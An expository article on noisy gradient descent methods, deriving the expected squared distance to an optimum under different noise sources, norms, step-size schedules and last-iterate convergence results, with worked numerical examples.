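# Noisy gradient updates and the expected distance to an optimum

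## Noisy gradient methods and the distance to an optimum

Training a machine learning model means searching for values of its adjustable numbers, called parameters, that make its errors small. Most large models are trained with some variant of gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Many variants use an inexact direction. Some compute it from a small random part of the data to save time, and others deliberately add random numbers to it, for instance to protect the privacy of the people in the data. This randomness leaves the parameters some distance from the values an exact method would reach, and the expected squared distance measures how far, on average. Its value depends on which solution one measures from, how one defines distance between sets of parameters, and which random quantities one averages over.

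### Loss, gradient and the noisy update

Let θ stand for the parameters, written as a vector. For training example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the loss ℓᵢ(θ) is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse. A common choice is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The training loss is the average over the n examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of slopes of L, one per parameter, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent (GD) steps the opposite way:

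θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The step size η, or learning rate, multiplies the gradient. A gradient descent (GD) step needs a pass over the whole dataset. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead uses the gradient on one random example, or the average gradient on a small random batch. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) illustrates the saving with a dataset made of ten copies of a smaller one. A GD step on the large set takes ten times as much computation as a step on the small set and goes in the same direction, while an SGD step takes the same amount on both.

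A single formula covers GD, SGD and the methods that add noise deliberately:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η(∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ)

Here ξₜ is the gradient noise, the difference between the gradient the method uses and the exact one. Suppose a dataset has two examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)² in a single parameter θ. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, and the exact gradient at θ is θ itself. SGD uses either θ − 1 or θ + 1, with equal probability, so ξ is −1 or +1. At θ = 5 the two possible gradients are 4 and 6, and both move θ towards 0. At θ = 0 GD stays put, while SGD moves by η in either direction. Bottou and colleagues describe a similar example and call the area around the minimum a "region of confusion". This region explains why SGD often makes fast progress at first and then slows sharply. With a constant step size the parameter keeps moving, and its expected squared distance from 0 levels off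 at a positive value, the noise floor. We can find this value by tracking how the squared distance changes from one step to the next.

The expectation E is the average over all random outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the two-example problem E[ξ] = 0, so an SGD step equals the GD step on average. The gradient-noise covariance S describes the scatter around that average. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the noise in each coordinate, and its other entries measure how the noise in two coordinates varies together. Larger batches shrink S. For batches of B examples drawn with replacement, *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) gives the trace of S (the sum of its diagonal entries) as the average squared distance between single-example gradients and the full gradient, divided by B. Drawing without replacement multiplies this by (n − B)/(n − 1), which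 is zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

The noise in the two-example problem is additive, meaning it has the same size wherever θ is. If the losses were ½θ² and (3/2)θ² instead, the exact gradient would be 2θ, the single-example gradients would be θ and 3θ, and the noise would be −θ or +θ. Such multiplicative noise grows with the distance from the solution and disappears at the solution. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, use the term interpolation when one point minimises the loss of every example. The sampling noise is zero at that point.

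### Where the noise comes from

Five sources of ξ matter most in practice and in theory.

- In batch sampling, ξ is the difference between the average gradient on a random batch and the gradient on the whole dataset.
- With fresh label noise, the trainer adds a new random error to the label at every step, as in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025).
- With injected noise, the trainer adds random numbers of variance s² per coordinate, either to the gradient or to the weights just before computing the gradient.
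- Dropout switches off random units of a neural network at each step, so the gradient comes from a randomly thinned network.
- Differentially private training caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the total, so that the trained model reveals little about any one example.

Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024), in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, put batch sampling, label noise, injected noise and dropout into a common form. They replace L(θ) with a loss that also takes a random vector as input and equals L(θ) when this vector is zero. The average of ξ is zero when zero-mean noise is added directly to the gradient, but may not be when the noise is inside the loss. For example, with the loss θ⁴, adding noise to θ that is symmetric around zero and has variance s² changes the average gradient from 4θ³ to 4θ³ + 12s²θ, and the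 extra term pushes θ steadily towards 0.

Errors in the recorded labels stay the same at every step, unlike fresh label noise, so they change the training loss itself and move the point where it is lowest.

### Three meanings of the optimum

The training minimiser, θ̂, is the parameter vector with the lowest loss on the training dataset. The target parameters, θ⋆, have the lowest expected loss on new data from the same source. A trainer would like to find θ⋆ but does not know the distribution of the data, so minimises the training loss instead. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt et al., 2015) also uses separate symbols for the two points.

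Suppose a model predicts the label as θx and every input equals 1. Labels in the whole population average 0, so θ⋆ = 0. The four recorded labels are 2.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 1.3, which average 1, so θ̂ = 1 and the gap between θ̂ and θ⋆ is 1.

```
target θ⋆                 θ            training minimiser θ̂
    |---------------------|--------------|
    0                    0.6             1
```

Moving θ from 1 to 0.6 raises the training loss by 0.08 but cuts the squared distance to a target at 0 from 1 to 0.36. With random jitter of the same size, θ lands at 0.6 or 1.4 with equal probability, and the average squared distance rises to (0.36 + 1.96)/2 = 1.16. A steady shift can therefore help if it moves θ toward the target, while scatter centred on the starting point cannot. If the target were at 2, the move to 0.6 would raise the squared distance from 1 to 1.96.

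How SGD draws examples determines which of the two points it approaches. Bottou and colleagues point out that SGD minimises the training loss when it draws repeatedly and uniformly from a fixed dataset, but minimises the expected loss directly when it draws a new example from the population at every step. One-pass SGD does the latter, because it uses each training example only once. For convex losses, whose local minima are all global, one pass over n examples can bring the expected loss to within order 1/√n of its minimum, which is the best possible rate in general. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, a few more passes with the same tuning can push the expected loss outside this range.

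An overparametrised model has enough parameters to fit the training data exactly in many ways, so its training loss has many minimisers. Suppose a model with two parameters fits its only training example exactly when θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. Every point on that line has zero loss. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, proves that a strictly convex loss has at most one minimiser, but this loss is flat along the line and so is not strictly convex. Anyone reporting a distance must then say whether it is measured to the nearest point of the zero-loss set or to one particular point in it. The point (2, −1) is on the line, so its distance to the set is zero, but its squared distance to (½, ½), the solution closest to the origin, is 4.5. GD stops when it reaches such a set, but Shalova and colleagues show that some kinds of noise keep the parameters drifting along it.

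### Curvature and the M-norm

The ordinary squared length of a vector v is the sum of its squared entries, vᵀv. It treats all directions alike, though a loss rarely does. The curvature matrix H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records how steeply the loss bends in each direction. For a linear model with half the squared error as loss, H is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x. If the loss is quadratic with minimiser θ̂, then for v = θ − θ̂:

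L(θ) − L(θ̂) = ½ vᵀHv

The M-norm generalises both measures. For any positive semidefinite matrix M, meaning a symmetric matrix for which vᵀMv is never negative, it takes vᵀMv as the squared length of v. The choice M = I, the identity matrix, gives ordinary distance, and M = H gives twice the excess loss. Let H have 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Displacement v | Squared distance, M = I | Squared distance, M = H | Excess loss |
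|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 5) | 25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 5) | 26 | 5 | 2.5 |

The second point is five times as far from the minimiser as the first in ordinary distance, but its excess loss is a quarter of the first point's. Ordinary distance also depends on units. Recording the second input in metres instead of kilometres changes the size of its parameter, and hence vᵀv, but leaves vᵀHv unchanged. Sharpness summarises H in one number, either its largest eigenvalue (here 4) or its trace (here 4.04).

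Some nonzero vectors can have zero length in the H-norm. In the model whose zero-loss line is θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, moving by v = (1, −1) stays on that line, so vᵀHv = 0 although vᵀv = 2. The move may still change predictions on new inputs. Measuring excess loss on new data requires using the curvature matrix of the expected loss and measuring distance from θ⋆.

Constants differ between papers. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch SGD in Sketched Linear Regression* (2026) leaves the factor ½ out of the loss, so there the excess loss equals the squared distance itself. The same paper splits the expected squared distance into two parts, and the split holds in every M-norm:

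E‖θ − θ⋆‖²_M = ‖E[θ] − θ⋆‖²_M + E‖θ − E[θ]‖²_M

The first term comes from the average position of the parameters and the second from their scatter around it. For the jitter between 0.6 and 1.4, the two terms are 1 and 0.16.

Both terms depend on what E averages over. With the four labels held fixed, θ̂ is 1, and only the noise in training is random. If E also averages over the choice of dataset, θ̂ is random too. For four independent labels with error variance σ², its mean is θ⋆ and its expected squared distance from θ⋆ is σ²/4.

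### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Regularisation steers training away from the closest fit to the training data and towards solutions that may predict better. Explicit regularisation adds a penalty to the loss, such as (λ/2)‖θ‖², which favours small parameters. In the four-label problem, λ = 2/3 moves the minimiser from 1 to 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6.

In implicit regularisation, the training procedure itself leads to some solutions more readily than to others, without any change to the loss. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Dynamics in Neural Networks with Exponential Spline Activations* (2026) lists the learning rate, batch size and sampling scheme among the choices that can cause this. Noise is not necessary. For example, exact GD on the four-label problem, started at 0 with η = 0.1 and stopped after nine steps, ends at about 0.61, close to the penalised solution.

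Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, use this correspondence to measure implicit regularisation. They treat the trained parameters as the minimiser of the loss plus an unknown penalty, and look for the penalty whose gradient cancels the remaining loss gradient. At θ = 0.6 the loss gradient is −0.4, and a penalty gradient of λθ cancels it when λ = 2/3. In experiments their method recovered known penalties, including the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping. They caution that even if the gradients match closely, retraining with the estimated penalty might not reproduce the original model.

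### Two early results on noise

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, treated noise as an error to average away. They wanted the level x at which the expected response to an experiment equals a given value α, when each experiment returns only a noisy response yₙ. One application was finding the dose to which a given fraction of subjects respond, from yes-or-no observations. Their rule was

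xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ(α − yₙ)

with steps aₙ that shrink like 1/n. Such steps add up to infinity, so the search can cover any distance, while their squares have a finite sum, which limits the total effect of the noise. For bounded responses whose expected value never decreases with x and has a positive slope at the solution, Robbins and Monro proved that the expected squared distance to the solution goes to zero. With α = 0 and a noisy gradient as the response, the rule is SGD in one dimension. On the two-example problem above, with step size 1/t at step t, the parameter after t steps is the plain average of t random draws from −1 and +1, and its expected squared distance from 0 is 1/t.

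Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied a case in which noise changes the solution. The method adds a new random vector, with mean zero and variance s² per coordinate, to the input each time it trains the network on an example. Bishop showed that, for squared error, small s² and a large dataset, minimising the average noisy error is equivalent to minimising the ordinary error plus s² times a penalty. The penalty is half the average squared slope of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so it favours functions that change little when the input changes a little.

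For a linear model, the slopes are the parameters themselves, and the penalty is exactly (s²/2)‖θ‖² for noise of any size. Input noise of variance 2/3 in the four-label problem therefore moves the minimiser from 1 to 0.6. The shrinking steps of Robbins and Monro would remove the scatter around 0.6 but would not bring θ back to 1.

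## Deriving the expected squared distance and choosing the norm

Each step of a noisy gradient method moves the parameters towards the minimiser and adds noise. The noise floor is the expected squared distance at which these two effects balance. Both effects can be derived algebraically from the update rule. For a quadratic loss, the calculation is exact and the floor depends heavily on the norm used to measure distance.

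Below, θ̂ is the minimiser of L, the loss whose gradient is the exact gradient. For one-pass SGD, L is the expected loss, and the same algebra holds with θ⋆ in place of θ̂.

### One step of noisy descent

Write gₜ = ∇L(θₜ) + ξₜ for the noisy gradient. Subtracting θ̂ from both sides of the update and taking squared lengths gives

‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖² = ‖θₜ − θ̂‖² − 2η gₜᵀ(θₜ − θ̂) + η²‖gₜ‖²

Now hold θₜ fixed and average over the noise in this one step, which is the conditional expectation given θₜ. If the noise has mean zero, the average of gₜ is ∇L(θₜ), and the average of ‖gₜ‖² is ‖∇L(θₜ)‖² plus the trace of S. Collecting terms:

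E[‖θₜ₊₁ − θ̂‖² | θₜ] = ‖θₜ − η∇L(θₜ) − θ̂‖² + η² tr S(θₜ)

The first term is the squared distance after an exact GD step from the same point, and the second is the increase caused by the noise. This holds for any differentiable loss. For small η, the progress from the GD step is proportional to η, while the increase from the noise is proportional to η², so with smaller steps the expected squared distance levels off at a lower value.

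Going from one step to many requires knowing how much a GD step shrinks the distance. Suppose L is μ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, and β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Then for step sizes up to 2/(μ + β), a GD step multiplies the distance to θ̂ by at most 1 − ημ. If tr S never exceeds a constant V, the expected squared distance Dₜ obeys

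Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ημ)² Dₜ + η²V

and it settles at or below ηV/(μ(2 − ημ)).

Sampling noise may have no such ceiling, because it can grow with the distance from the solution. The standard bound in the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* avoids the problem by using only the noise at the minimiser. It applies to SGD with one example per step when each example's loss is convex and β-smooth, the average loss is μ-strongly convex and η is below 1/(2β):

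E‖θₜ − θ̂‖² ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖² + 2η tr S(θ̂)/μ

The average squared length of a single-example gradient is at most 4β times the excess loss plus 2 tr S(θ̂). The excess-loss term grows with distance from θ̂. The proof works because the pull towards θ̂ subtracts 2η times the excess loss from the expected squared distance, which is enough to offset that term when η is this small.

The bound is loose for the two-example problem with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². Here μ = 1 and the noise variance is 1, so with η = 0.1 the bound gives a floor of 0.2. The exact floor is 0.1/1.9, or 0.0526, about a quarter of that. The bound has the right dependence on η but is a poor estimate of the actual distance. Under interpolation, tr S(θ̂) is zero, so the bound falls to zero even with a constant step size.

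The same bound gives the number of steps needed. Reducing the expected squared distance to ε requires a step size at most of order εμ/tr S(θ̂), so the number of steps grows like 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. When the noise at the solution is negligible, the number of steps depends mainly on β/μ, a condition number that compares the steepest curvature with the flattest. In earlier analyses, the number of steps grew with the square of such a ratio, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz algorithm* (2013) reduced this to linear growth.

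### The exact covariance on a quadratic

For a quadratic loss the gradient is H(θ − θ̂), and the update becomes

θₜ₊₁ − θ̂ = (I − ηH)(θₜ − θ̂) − ηξₜ

Let the noise be additive, with covariance S, and independent from step to step. Write Cₜ for the covariance matrix of θₜ. The fresh noise is uncorrelated with θₜ, so the two contributions add:

Cₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH) Cₜ (I − ηH) + η²S

If H has only positive eigenvalues, this recursion settles whenever η is below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest of them. Setting Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ = C and dividing by η gives the stationary covariance:

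HC + CH − ηHCH = ηS

For small steps the third term on the left is negligible. Substituting C = ηΓ leaves

HΓ + ΓH = S

which is called the Lyapunov equation. The stationary covariance is therefore about ηΓ, where Γ depends on the curvature and the noise but not on the step size.

Along an eigenvector of H with curvature h, noise of variance s² that is uncorrelated with the noise in other directions gives an exact stationary variance of

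ηs²/(h(2 − ηh))

*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for one parameter. The small-step approximation, ηs²/(2h), is too low by a fraction ηh/2. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (2026) derives the matching result for matrices, with an error of order η in the scaled covariance C/η.

The effect of batch size also follows from the equation. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) considers batches of B fresh examples, so S is the single-example covariance divided by B. The stationary covariance is then proportional to η/B to leading order, so doubling the batch lowers the floor about as much as halving the step size. The paper also notes that if the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a correct statistical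 model, the single-example covariance at the solution equals H. The Lyapunov equation then gives Γ = I/(2B), so the parameters scatter equally in all directions, even if the curvatures are very unequal.

Real losses are rarely quadratic, but smooth ones look quadratic close to a minimum. For strongly convex losses, Keslin and Wu (2026) prove in *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* that, after the early steps, the path of deviations from the minimiser, divided by √η, approaches an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process as η shrinks. This process is a random motion with a steady pull back to the centre, and its covariance is the same Γ. At any fixed η, a non-quadratic loss can also shift the mean.

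These results assume that η multiplies the noise, as it does when the noise is part of the gradient. Adding noise of fixed variance ω² directly to the parameters reverses the effect of small steps. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the stationary variance in that case as ω²/(ηh(2 − ηh)), which grows without limit as η shrinks because the pull towards the minimum weakens while the noise stays the same. With h = 1 and ω² = 0.01, halving η from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the variance from 0.053 to 0.103. Langevin methods, which use noise to draw samples from a probability distribution, make ω² proportional to η, so the stationary variance approaches a positive constant as η shrinks.

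The formula also shows when ordinary scatter becomes instability. As ηh approaches 2, the variance grows without limit, and beyond 2 each step overshoots the optimum by more than the error it corrects. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) distinguish noise-driven oscillation, which occurs at any fixed step size, from curvature-driven oscillation. In their simulation of SGD on a one-parameter quadratic with curvature 1, the parameter oscillated at every step size but diverged only when η passed 2.

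### Zero-mean noise cannot help on a quadratic

The split of the expected squared distance into a mean part and a scatter part holds for any fixed point w, not only for θ⋆. To see why, let m = E[θₜ] and write θₜ − w as (θₜ − m) + (m − w). Then

‖θₜ − w‖²_M = ‖θₜ − m‖²_M + 2(m − w)ᵀM(θₜ − m) + ‖m − w‖²_M

The middle term averages to zero because θₜ − m does. For any vector u, uᵀMu equals tr(M uuᵀ), so the first term averages to tr(M Cov θₜ). The result is

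E‖θₜ − w‖²_M = ‖E[θₜ] − w‖²_M + tr(M Cov θₜ)

On a quadratic the gradient is linear in θ, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the average position. If the noise has mean zero at every θ, then

E[θₜ₊₁] = E[θₜ] − ηH(E[θₜ] − θ̂)

which is the GD update. Started from the same place, the noisy method therefore has the GD iterate as its mean at every step, and

E‖θₜ − w‖²_M − ‖θₜ(GD) − w‖²_M = tr(M Cov θₜ) ≥ 0

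Added noise cannot reduce the expected squared distance to any fixed point w, in any norm. The point can be the training minimiser or the unknown target parameters, as long as it does not depend on the training noise. The step size may change over time if the trainer sets the schedule in advance. The noise may also grow with distance, since only its mean matters. The inequality holds for each dataset separately, so it also holds on average over datasets.

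In the four-label problem, GD stopped after nine steps ends at 0.61, which is closer than the training minimiser to a target at 0. Injecting gradient noise of variance 1 leaves the average endpoint at 0.61 but adds a variance of 0.045, so the expected squared distance to the target rises from 0.375 to 0.420. The improvement over the training minimiser comes entirely from stopping early, and the noise reduces it.

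The theorem is about averages, so single runs can still land closer to the target. In the earlier example of random jitter between 0.6 and 1.4, half the runs fall within 0.7 of a target at 0, while the point at 1 does not. A trainer who could recognise the good runs, for example with fresh validation data, could benefit from the scatter, but choosing among runs uses extra information about the target.

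The argument assumes that the loss is quadratic and that the noise in the gradient has mean zero. If the loss is not quadratic, the average gradient usually differs from the gradient at the average position, so noise can shift the mean. Bishop's input noise violates the second assumption even for a linear model, where it acts as a penalty.

### A steep direction and a flat one

This example has two parameters and H = diag(1, 0.1), so the first direction is ten times as steep as the second. Each coordinate of the gradient has added noise of variance s² = 1. The table gives the exact results for two step sizes.

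| Step size | Direction | Error kept per step | Steps to cut the error tenfold | Stationary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | steep | 0.9 | 22 | 0.0526 |
| 0.1 | flat | 0.99 | 229 | 0.5025 |
| 0.05 | steep | 0.95 | 45 | 0.0256 |
| 0.05 | flat | 0.995 | 459 | 0.2506 |

At η = 0.1 the floor is 0.0526 + 0.5025 = 0.555 in ordinary distance, and about 90% of it comes from the flat direction. Both directions receive new noise with the same variance, η²s² = 0.01, at each step, but noise decays more slowly in the flat direction, so much more of it accumulates there. After 100 steps, a random perturbation retains 37% of its size in the flat direction and less than 0.01% in the steep one.

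In the H-norm the floor is 1 × 0.0526 + 0.1 × 0.5025 = 0.103, and the excess loss is half of that. The two directions now contribute almost equally, because the flat direction scatters about ten times as much but each unit of its scatter raises the loss a tenth as much.

Halving η roughly halves the floor, to 0.276 in ordinary distance and 0.051 in the H-norm, but shrinking the slow error tenfold then takes 459 steps instead of 229. Doubling the batch would also halve sampling noise, while keeping the step count at 229. Each step would use twice as many examples, though, so the total number of gradient evaluations would be almost the same as for 459 ordinary steps. The larger batch has an advantage mainly when hardware can process the extra examples in parallel.

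Without noise, the best constant step size for this problem would be much larger. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture notes, derives it as 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H. Here it equals 1.82, and GD then cuts the error tenfold in about 12 steps. With the injected noise, the same step size gives a stationary variance of exactly 10 in each direction, so the floor is 20, which is 36 times the floor at η = 0.1.

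### Why trainers shrink the step size

It makes sense to start with large steps, which remove the initial error quickly, and then shrink them, because small steps leave less scatter. The table gives the flat coordinate's expected squared distance from its minimum when it starts 10 away, under two constant step sizes and one decaying schedule, all with the same injected noise.

| Step size at step t | After 459 steps | After 918 steps | After 9,180 steps |
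|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.503 |
| 0.05 | 1.252 | 0.261 | 0.251 |
| 1/(2 + 0.1t) | 0.359 | 0.146 | 0.011 |

The smaller constant step is worse at 459 steps and better at 918, so the better choice depends on how long training lasts. The third row uses a schedule from Hu and colleagues, who solve it exactly. Its squared mean error falls as 1/t² and its variance as 1/t, so their sum goes to zero.

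The schedule in the third row does well partly because its constants suit a curvature of 0.1. With steps of 1/t instead, as in the method of Robbins and Monro, each step multiplies the same coordinate's mean error by 1 − 0.1/t. The product of these factors falls roughly like t to the power −0.1, so cutting the error tenfold takes about five billion steps. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* proves that with steps of 1/t SGD on a smooth, strongly convex loss converges to the minimiser with probability one, given a limit on how fast the noise grows, but that convergence can be too slow for practical training, as it is here.

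If the loss is convex but has no minimum curvature μ, the step sizes usually decay more slowly. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* bounds the excess loss of a weighted average of the iterates by two terms. One is the squared initial distance divided by the sum of the step sizes, and the other is proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the sum of the step sizes. If the steps are proportional to 1/tᵃ, slower decay makes the first term smaller, while faster decay makes the second smaller until a reaches ½. Steps of order 1/√t balance the two terms, and both then fall like 1/√t, apart from a logarithmic factor.

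Averaging the iterates is another way to reduce scatter. At each step, an exponential moving average combines a fraction b of its old value with a fraction 1 − b of the new parameters. Hu and colleagues' formula for the variance of this average shows that averaging also works less well in flat directions. With b = 0.99 and η = 0.1 in the two-direction example, averaging removes 91% of the variance in the steep direction but only half in the flat one. Successive values of the flat coordinate are so similar that averaging about a hundred of them cancels less of the noise.

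Hu and colleagues also compared these methods on an image generator with 675 million parameters. They trained it once with a constant step size, then branched from five late points in that run, reducing the step size a hundredfold over 40,000 steps in each branch. They measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better images. The baseline was a constant step size with a moving average. Decay with a moving average beat it at four of the five starting points and was slightly worse at the fifth, while decay without averaging did not beat it. Combining decay and averaging also gave the smallest fluctuations in the parameters but slowed further progress, the trade-off the quadratic predicts. Because all five branches came from a single training run, the comparison does not show how much the gains would vary between runs.

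### What each norm measures

Taking M to be a power of H, Hᵖ, multiplies the squared error in a direction of curvature h by hᵖ. In the two-direction example with η = 0.1, this changes both the floor and its main source:

| M | Floor | Share from the flat direction | What the norm measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| H⁻¹ | 5.08 | 99% | Error where the loss says little about the parameters |
| I | 0.555 | 91% | Distance between parameter vectors |
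| H | 0.103 | 49% | Twice the excess loss |
| H² | 0.058 | 9% | Squared length of the gradient |

Ordinary distance suits questions about the parameters, such as whether a regression has recovered the true coefficients or how far apart two trained models are. The H-norm suits questions about performance, provided H comes from the loss we care about. The H²-norm matters because many results for non-convex losses bound only the size of the gradient. In this example, the H²-norm is small even though the flat coordinate is still far from converged.

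Moving between norms uses the smallest and largest eigenvalues of H:

λ_min ‖v‖² ≤ vᵀHv ≤ λ_max ‖v‖²

By itself, a floor of 0.103 in the H-norm implies only that the ordinary squared distance lies between 0.103 and 1.03. The ratio of these bounds is the condition number λ_max/λ_min, here 10. The same factor appears when a proof converts from one norm to the other and back. If training shrinks the squared distance to a fraction r of its initial value, the excess loss shrinks to at most 10r of its initial value. This conversion weakens a guarantee only slightly in a two-parameter example but can make it worthless for a large model.

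One of the two problems simulated in *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime* (Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) has 300 parameters and eigenvalues of H that fall like 1/i⁴, so its condition number is about eight billion. SGD eventually converges exponentially fast on such a problem, but only after a number of steps of order 1/(ηλ_min), about ten billion here. The simulation ran for a million steps. Over that range the excess loss fell like a power of the number of steps, at the rate the paper's theory predicted, and the exponential guarantee was not useful.

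Useful guarantees without a condition number often measure the start and the end in different norms. GD on a quadratic shows why this works. After t steps, a direction with curvature h and initial error v₀ contributes

h(1 − ηh)²ᵗ v₀²

to the squared H-norm. If ηh is at most 1, this is no more than h e^(−2ηht) v₀². For a given t, the factor h e^(−2ηht) is largest at h = 1/(2ηt), where it equals 1/(2eηt), with e ≈ 2.718. Steep directions have already shrunk, and very flat ones hardly affect the loss. Summing over directions gives

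‖θₜ − θ̂‖²_H ≤ ‖θ₀ − θ̂‖²/(2eηt)

with ordinary distance on the right and no λ_min anywhere. A direction with curvature 10⁻¹⁰ may stay at its starting value for the whole of training without spoiling the bound.

Berthier, Bach and Gaillard (2020), in *Tight Nonparametric Convergence Rates for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extend this idea to a family of norms. They study noiseless least squares, in which some linear rule gives every label exactly, so the only noise comes from the random inputs and is proportional to the error. They track the expected squared error in the Hᵖ-norm, where p = 0 gives ordinary squared distance and p = 1 gives twice the excess loss on new data. After n examples, this expected squared error falls roughly like n to the power −(α + p). The number α measures how easy the problem is. It is the smaller of two quantities, one for how little of the solution lies in flat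 directions and one for how little of the inputs does.

The exponent comes from the GD calculation. If the initial error is finite in the H^(−α)-norm, the factor to maximise is h^(α+p) e^(−2ηht), and its maximum over h is proportional to t^(−(α+p)). Each extra power of H in the norm therefore makes the rate faster by one power of t. In a problem with α = ½, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the squared distance by a factor of 10 and the excess loss by a factor of 1,000. Quoting only the excess loss would make the parameters look much closer to the optimum than they are.

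### Guarantees for the last iterate

Berthier and colleagues proved their upper bound on the excess loss only for the best iterate so far, and left open whether it holds for the last. This matters because people who train models commonly keep the final parameters. Random fluctuations can raise the expected loss from one step to the next, so a proof about the average or best iterate does not rule out a bad final one.

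Varre and colleagues settled much of this question for noiseless least squares. Starting from zero, with a step size proportional to 1/ln T for a run of T steps, they bound the expected excess loss of the last iterate by

3R‖θ⋆‖² ln(T)/T

where R is an upper limit on the squared length of the inputs. Their proof follows the diagonal entries of the error's second-moment matrix E[(θₜ − θ⋆)(θₜ − θ⋆)ᵀ] in the eigenvector directions of H. With additive noise these entries evolve separately. With random inputs, an error in one direction creates noise in the others, so all of them have to be tracked together. Under further assumptions on the inputs and the solution, the same approach gives rates faster than 1/T.

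In 2025, two groups extended such bounds from least squares to smooth convex losses. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues showed in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* that with a well-tuned step size, the expected excess loss of the last iterate is of order 1/T + σ̂/√T, up to logarithms, where σ̂² is the gradient variance at the solution. *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems* contains closely related bounds for step sizes below 1/β. These bounds do not adapt to interpolation, so a step size chosen for noisy gradients does not automatically give the faster rate when the noise at the solution vanishes.

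Most of the later work concerns the step size η = 1/β, known as the greedy step size. It includes the randomised Kaczmarz method, which solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly picking one equation at random and moving to the nearest point that satisfies it. Under interpolation, the guaranteed rates at this step size have improved quickly:

| Work | Losses | Excess loss of the last iterate |
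|---|---|---|
| Attia and colleagues | smooth convex | order 1/T^(1/2) |
| Dereziński and Dong | quadratic | order 1/T^(3/4) |
| Schliserman and Koren | smooth convex | order 1/T, up to logarithms |

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) uses two norms in its bound, as in the GD calculation above. It measures the initial squared distance in the ordinary norm and the final one in the M-norm, where M is η times the curvature matrix. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) covers every constant step size below 2/β and allows noise at the solution. Its bound is the squared initial distance over ηT, plus ησ̂², up to logarithms and factors that grow as η nears 2/β. The second term is a noise floor proportional to the step size, as on the quadratic.

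These results describe how fast the loss falls as T grows, but their constants are too large to predict a particular run. At the greedy step size without noise, Schliserman and Koren's bound is 1056 (1 + ln T)³/T times β‖θ₀ − θ̂‖². Smoothness alone keeps the initial excess loss at or below half of β‖θ₀ − θ̂‖², and their bound falls below that limit only after more than ten million steps.

None of these guarantees bounds the distance to a particular solution. Attia and colleagues make this explicit for linear systems. Their result holds even if some directions have no curvature, but it bounds the squared error in the equations, not the distance to a solution.

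### Directions with no curvature

If H has a zero eigenvalue, the loss is constant along the corresponding direction and nothing pulls the parameters back. With injected noise, the variance in that direction grows by η²s² at every step, so after t steps it is

η²s²t

With η = 0.1 and s² = 1, noise along a flat direction adds 10 to the expected squared distance after 1,000 steps and 100 after 10,000, while the training loss stays the same. Ordinary distance then has no noise floor, although the H-norm still has one.

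In the two-parameter model that fits its only example when θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, H has eigenvalue 2 perpendicular to the zero-loss line and 0 along it. After 1,000 training steps from (½, ½) with the same noise and step size, the expected squared distance is 0.028 to the line and 10.03 to the starting point. If the expected loss on new data has curvature 0.1 along the line, drift along the line alone raises the expected excess loss on that data by ½ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5.

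In practice, a direction with very small curvature can be hard to tell from a perfectly flat one. With h = 0.001, the variance eventually levels off at 50, but after 1,000 steps it has reached only 9.1. That is close to the 10 it would reach in a flat direction, where it grows without limit.

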